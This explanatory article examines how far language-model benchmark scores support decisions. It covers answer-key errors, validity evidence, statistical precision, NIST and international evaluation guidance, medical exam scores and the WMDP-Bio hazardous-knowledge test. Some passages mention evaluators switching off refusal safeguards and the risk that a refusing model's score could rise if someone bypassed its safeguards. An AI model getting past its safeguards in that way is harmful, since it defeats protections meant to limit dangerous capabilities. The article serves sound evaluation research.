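If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and no model matches them, a perfect model scores 95%. Two models that answer 98% and 96% of the sound questions correctly would score 93.1% and 91.2%, so the gap between them barely narrows. But the second model makes twice as many real mistakes as the first, which is not apparent from scores that imply error rates of 6.9% and 8.8%.

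The models' ranking can also reverse. If the weaker model matches half the wrong keys, perhaps because it saw the benchmark in training, its score rises by 2.5 points to 93.7% and it overtakes the better model. This matters less at lower scores, where models usually differ by more than a few points.

Ambiguous questions add noise. Suppose ten of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or about 5%, each have two defensible answers, and two otherwise perfect models choose between them at random. The difference between their scores would then have a standard deviation of

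√(2 × 10 × 0.25) / 198 = 1.1 percentage points

As of September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page score 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of 0.75 points.

Correcting faulty questions can change a ranking substantially when scores are this close. Truong and colleagues cite a revision of GSM8K, in which about 5% of the original questions were invalid. The corrections moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from the bottom to second place.

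If 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, or about 16, GPT-6 Astra must have received credit for at least nine of them, because its score of 96.3% means it missed only about seven questions. Some of the invalid questions may be ambiguous ones whose keyed answer is still the most plausible option, the model may have learned the keys, or the 8% estimate may be too high. Experts would have to go through the disputed questions to find out which explanation is right, because the score is the same in each case.

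## What evidence does a score need before it informs a decision?

Suppose experts settled every disputed question in GPQA Diamond, and a model then scored 90% on the corrected test. A chemical company is deciding whether its researchers should use the model. The score directly shows only that the model chose the right option on about 178 of 198 questions. The company also needs to know whether the model would do as well on similar questions, whether it would do so because it knows the science, and whether that knowledge would help in the laboratory. Any of these claims could be false even if the one before it is true, so each needs its own evidence.

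### Four kinds of validity evidence

Content validity is how fully a test covers what the claim is about. An evaluator can check it by listing the topics and skills that make up the ability, ideally before looking at the benchmark, and having experts sort the questions under them. The score can't support claims about any topic that has no questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is little evidence about problems with large, awkward numbers. Rerunning the test with such numbers would show how much this matters.

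Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that use different material or a different method. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined this for machine translations of MMLU, which evaluators often use to test models in smaller languages. It compared 29 models' scores on the translations with their scores on tests written in the language itself, including Estonian school exams and the Danish citizenship test. The agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.89 for tests close to a school or university curriculum to 0.51 for SwedishFacts, a test about Swedish people and events. At these values, the two tests would disagree on the order of roughly 20 of the 406 pairs of models at best and 100 at worst.

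A score has discriminant validity if it does not simply track something other than the ability it is meant to measure. For language models, that other thing is most likely general strength. A large model beats a small one on almost any test, so tests of quite different things can rank models the same way. To account for this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

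The clearest improvement was for Skolprov, which combines the Swedish university entrance exam with licensing exams for several health professions. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 25.3%. For SwedishFacts, the researchers could not distinguish any improvement from chance. This could be due to its local content or its format, since it was also the only free-form test in the study. However, 29 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

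Criterion validity is agreement between the score and an outcome that somebody cares about, such as the number of mistakes a model makes in a hospital's records. Researchers can test it by measuring both for a range of models and checking how well the score predicts the outcome. This is the most direct evidence for a decision, but it also takes the most work to collect, because someone has to measure the outcome.

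### What benchmark papers provide

Few benchmarks come with all four. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count as evidence. About 35% compared the benchmark with similar ones, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested.

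These percentages are approximate. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for benchmark builders, who should define the ability they want to measure and keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score. Builders should also use a representative sample of questions, check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors models make and explain why the test is relevant to real use. The researchers apply the checklist to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied with inferring "logical reasoning" from that, which GSM8K's creators also mention.

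### Better benchmarks, better statistics or better theory?

The checklist is meant to help make each benchmark valid. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025), who also worked on the review, doubts that this is the right goal. He argues that users want to know whether a language model can do mathematics, and that a statistical model should be able to combine the many mathematics benchmarks into a better estimate of that ability, even if every one of them has flaws.

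Earlier attempts to do this ran into the problem of general strength. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, but when researchers applied it to language models, the main "ability" it found was often a stand-in for the number of parameters. In Kearns's alternative, a model's size helps to predict its abilities, which predict its benchmark scores with some measurement error. He fitted it to results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it matched the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than a method based on the relationship between size and performance.

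Combining benchmarks works best if their errors are independent. If each of *m* benchmarks has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

If 20 benchmarks each have an error of 6 points, their average has an error of 1.3 points when the errors are independent but 4.3 points when their correlation is 0.5. Multiple-choice benchmarks are likely to share errors because scores on them depend on the same test-taking skills and because benchmarks often reuse data. Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from existing ones. Kearns's method can remove the influence of model size, but if every test of an ability uses lettered options, averaging the scores cannot separate the ability from skill at choosing among lettered options.

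Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects to starting from benchmarks because, without a theory of the ability being measured, researchers tend to test whatever they have data for and call it reasoning. Freiesleben wants them to start with a nomological network, which is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For example, in one well-supported theory of human intelligence, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and it should correlate with working memory. Researchers would then write tests for the narrow tasks and check whether the scores relate to each other as the theory predicts. If they don't, either the tests or the theory must change.

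Freiesleben compares this with two other accounts of validity. Under the causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. He thinks this demands too much, because research on the inner workings of language models has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition. Under the inferential account, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. He accepts that this avoids the question of whether the ability exists, but finds it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

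Kearns's results point to a problem with Freiesleben's proposal. Under the human theory, abilities should correlate because a general factor lies behind them. Language models' scores also correlate, but apparently in large part because some models are bigger than others, so the scores could match the human theory for the wrong reason. Freiesleben regards the human network only as a starting point and expects that the one for language models may differ.

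For someone making a decision, the inferential account is probably the most useful of the three. A hospital that wants to know whether a model copies medication lists correctly needs evidence for one particular use of one score, not a theory of reasoning. Freiesleben's view allows for this, since he expects the inferential tradition to matter more once people consider the legal and ethical consequences of scores. His argument is strongest against broad claims, such as the claim that a model "can reason" because it did well on a reasoning benchmark.

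### How precise is a score?

Even a perfectly valid test has a limited number of questions, and a model might have been lucky or unlucky with the ones it got. For a model that scores 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 4.2 points here, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. If evaluators drew many such tests from the same pool of questions and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on the pool. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point either way would take about 3,500 in total.

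The right interval depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of the same kind that the test might have included.

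Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model always gets 168 of the 198 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 89.9%, and the 95% intervals are:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±3.6 points |
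| 100 | ±0.2 points | ±3.6 points |

Repeating the test soon gives a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but hardly improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, because 100 runs still cover only 198 questions. An evaluator checking a developer's published score can use the narrow interval for benchmark accuracy. The chemical company needs the wide interval for generalized accuracy, since its researchers won't be asking the questions in GPQA Diamond. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

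Comparing two models is easier if both answered the same questions, because only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong affect the comparison. Suppose one model answers 178 correctly and another 184, a gap of three percentage points. If the higher-scoring model was right on 10 questions that the other missed, and wrong on 4 that the other got right, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time between equally good models. If it got everything the other model did and six more, the chance is 3%. The scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which applies unless the evaluator publishes results for each question.

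Keller and colleagues also recommend a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. In a simple version,

ln [ P(correct) / P(wrong) ] = ability − difficulty

This approach usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy because its difficulty estimates draw on every language model tested, but it requires more assumptions. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 commercial models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A chemical company would have reason to examine the chemistry questions separately, although using only a subset would give an even wider interval.

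The approach can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. The models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same argument question varied more. Consistent failures are easier to manage because a user can find out which questions cause them.

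None of these intervals accounts for differences between the benchmark's questions and the questions a claim is about. Generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark, and GPQA Diamond kept only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts missed. A company's own questions have not passed through that filter, so its researchers could see an accuracy well outside 86–94%.

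### What official guidance asks for

NIST also released a draft guide to running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. Its practices are voluntary and cover three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft appears not to have been replaced by July, when an international group of government institutes still cited the January version in its own guidance.

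Researchers at Princeton University argue in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. They support its request that evaluators qualify their claims and its suggestion to publish transcripts, but they also want evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording of the instructions and report how severe the failures are. They tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and found that a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability had improved much less than accuracy. They also point out that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the work but not when the system acts alone. Their evidence comes from agents, but the point about checking applies equally to a model that answers questions.

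The July guidance came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The UK's AI Security Institute announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) as the network's first best-practice document. The guidance, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then read some of the questions, check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for the models being tested, and document how it relates to their purpose. If a program or a model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

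Much of the document is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator might try different prompts, allow more reasoning or switch off safeguards that make the model refuse. Because this amounts to tuning the test to the model, the network wants evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

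On a small benchmark, this makes the final score much less precise. It would leave 40 to 59 of GPQA Diamond's questions for that score, and the interval around a score of 90% would grow from about 4 points either way to 8 or 9. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the share. For GPQA Diamond, it would make more sense to tune on the other questions in the full set of 448.

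The network asks for uncertainty estimates, several runs per question and complete records of the settings, but it does not cover how to interpret the results. Evaluators who followed it would produce a well-documented score but would still have to argue that the score supports the decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to the network, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, reproducibility and external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the test.

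### Do medical exam scores predict clinical performance?

A licensing exam is only one of several checks on a doctor, alongside years of supervised work with patients. People who hear that someone passed the exam reasonably assume that the person has passed the other checks too. Language models also do very well on medical licensing questions, and Freiesleben warns that people make the same kind of assumption about them, although nobody has done the other checks on the models.

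The tasks also differ. An exam question describes a patient in one paragraph, gives the facts needed to answer and lists the options. A hospital record can run to many pages, with old diagnoses, repeated notes and missing results, and the reader has to work out what matters. A model that does well on the exam could still miss a detail in the record that changes the correct answer.

To find out whether exam scores predict performance on records, researchers would need to measure both for the same models, with clinicians grading the work on records. They would also have to check whether exam scores improve on predictions based on model size alone, as Thellmann and colleagues did for translated tests. Alaa and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that medical benchmarks should put construct validity first. Thellmann and colleagues cite that paper as showing that high benchmark scores do not predict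 real-world performance.

Several other related results do not show whether exam scores predict clinical skill. Scores on translated MMLU predicted scores on Skolprov, including its medical licensing questions, but both are exams. Kim and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-form answers about the same hospital discharge summaries, but did not compare exam knowledge with work on records. Bedi and colleagues showed that models lose accuracy on licensing questions when the correct option is missing, which is a reason for caution about exam scores, but they did not measure clinical skill.

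Even if high exam scores do not predict good clinical work, exams may help rule out weak models. A model that scores 50% under a fair test probably lacks knowledge that the work requires. Exams are less useful for choosing among strong models. When every candidate scores between 92% and 96%, the exam can hardly separate them, even if scores correlate with clinical performance across all models.

### What can a test of hazardous knowledge show?

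Governments also want scores to inform decisions about dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, the data company Scale published a chemistry benchmark to help US agencies judge the risk of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is an older, widely used example. Subject experts wrote the four-option questions in its biology part, WMDP-Bio, which cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but not itself harmful. A developer could add safeguards because of a high score, or take a low one as reassurance that a model is safe to release.

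*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used WMDP-Bio to test a safety measure that removes documents about potentially dangerous biology from training data so that models would know less about the subject. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on ordinary data. Before relying on the benchmark, they looked for shortcuts and found many. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and three language models scored 50–55% without seeing the questions.

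They therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. Blind guessing would produce only about 20 such questions. The table compares a model trained on ordinary data with one trained on filtered data:

| Questions | Number | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| Answerable from the options | 405 | 73.3% | 56.8% |
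| Remaining ("Robust") | 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% |

After correction for blind guessing, the filtered model scores 22% on the full test, which suggests that it kept a fair amount of knowledge, but it scores only 12% on the Robust version. Shortcuts explain only part of this drop, since the questions removed to make the Robust version may have included some of the easier ones, and a model can sometimes recognise the right option because it knows the subject. The ordinary model still leads by about nine points on the Robust questions, so the filtering reduced knowledge as well as skill at exploiting the options.

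O'Brien and colleagues made another version for cloze scoring, dropping 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options and leaving 1,076. On this version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. A reader might conclude that these models had no knowledge of the subject from the cloze result alone, or a good deal from the full test alone. The two results are compatible because the cloze format is harder for a model with partial knowledge, which can't compare the options.

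A model can also score low despite knowing the material. Filtering might have removed so many exam-style documents that the filtered models were unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, after removing any with relevant biology. Scores on the Robust questions rose by only about two points for each, and the filtered models stayed well behind. This is good evidence that their low scores reflect missing knowledge.

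Commercial models need different checks because their safeguards may make them refuse questions, as Claude Fable 5's did on GPQA Diamond. If a model refused most of the questions on a test of hazardous knowledge, its low score would reflect its safeguards rather than its knowledge, and the score could rise sharply if someone bypassed them. The international network therefore asks evaluators to report whether safeguards were on.

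A test that provides no outside information can also understate what a system with a search tool can do. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions of this kind. Their low scores without the passage therefore reflect what they remember, and a system with a search tool might find the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the same tool directly, in which case the model might contribute little.

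High scores are also hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP-Bio does not test the ability to cause harm, which may also require interpreting images or using tools over many steps. A model can answer questions about facts that experts associate with a threat and still be unable to guide someone through practical work, where much depends on skills that people learn by doing. A high score justifies running more demanding tests but can't replace them.

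The more demanding tests include human uplift studies, which measure whether people accomplish more with a model than with an alternative such as internet search. Randomised versions assign the model by chance, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who chose to use it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discuss the methods and their difficulties in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. In November, NIST published draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Researchers studying dangerous capabilities have to use harmless stand-in tasks, so even an uplift study doesn't measure the threat directly.

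### One decision, claim by claim

Imagine a hospital that wants a model to draft medication lists from patients' records, with a pharmacist checking every draft. Model A scores 95% on 1,000 medical exam questions and model B scores 92%. The hospital is inclined to choose A. That choice rests on several claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A answers more exam questions correctly than B | Identical settings, repeat runs and a question-by-question comparison |
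| A's lead reflects medical knowledge | Choices-only accuracy, free-form answers and a check for contamination |
| A drafts better medication lists | Both models' drafts for the same sample of records, with pharmacists as graders |
| Serious errors are rare | Enough records to put an upper limit on the error rate |
| Pharmacists work better with drafts than without | A randomised trial |
| The results still hold after an update | A repeat of the test on records |

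Suppose A correctly answered 50 questions that B missed, and B correctly answered 20 that A missed. A then leads by 3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.6, which supports the exam claim. Checking that the lead comes from medical knowledge would take more work. The hospital can probably skip that check, because a test on its own records will be more informative, whatever the reason for the exam scores.

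The hospital picks 400 records at random and has both models draft a list for each, using prompts developed on other records. Pharmacists grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. A's list is completely correct for 340 records (85%) and B's for 364 (91%). B alone is right on 40 records and A alone on 16, so B leads by 6 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 9.6. B is the better choice for this task, although it did worse on the exam. The hospital has no reason to prefer the exam's ranking to the one from its own records, though one reversal does not show that exam scores are useless in general.

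Suppose none of B's 400 drafts contained an error that could seriously harm a patient. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.75%, because at that rate a sample of 400 would contain none about 5% of the time. If the hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, it could have up to 75 dangerous drafts a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 records without a serious error, and the pharmacists' checks are essential until then.

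Those checks might work less well than the hospital hopes, because a pharmacist who has seen a hundred good drafts may read the next one less carefully than a list they wrote themselves. To find out, the hospital would have to compare pharmacists with and without the drafts. If 6% of final lists contain an error without the model and the hospital hopes to reduce that to 4%, it would need about 1,900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That may be too many for one hospital, but it could start with a smaller trial and look only for large effects.

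The developer will eventually replace model B with a new version, and the results may not carry over. If the hospital keeps the 400 records and the pharmacists' corrected lists private, it can test the new version on them before switching. It should add new records from time to time, because staff who keep adjusting their prompts to do well on the same 400 will gradually turn them into a tuning set.
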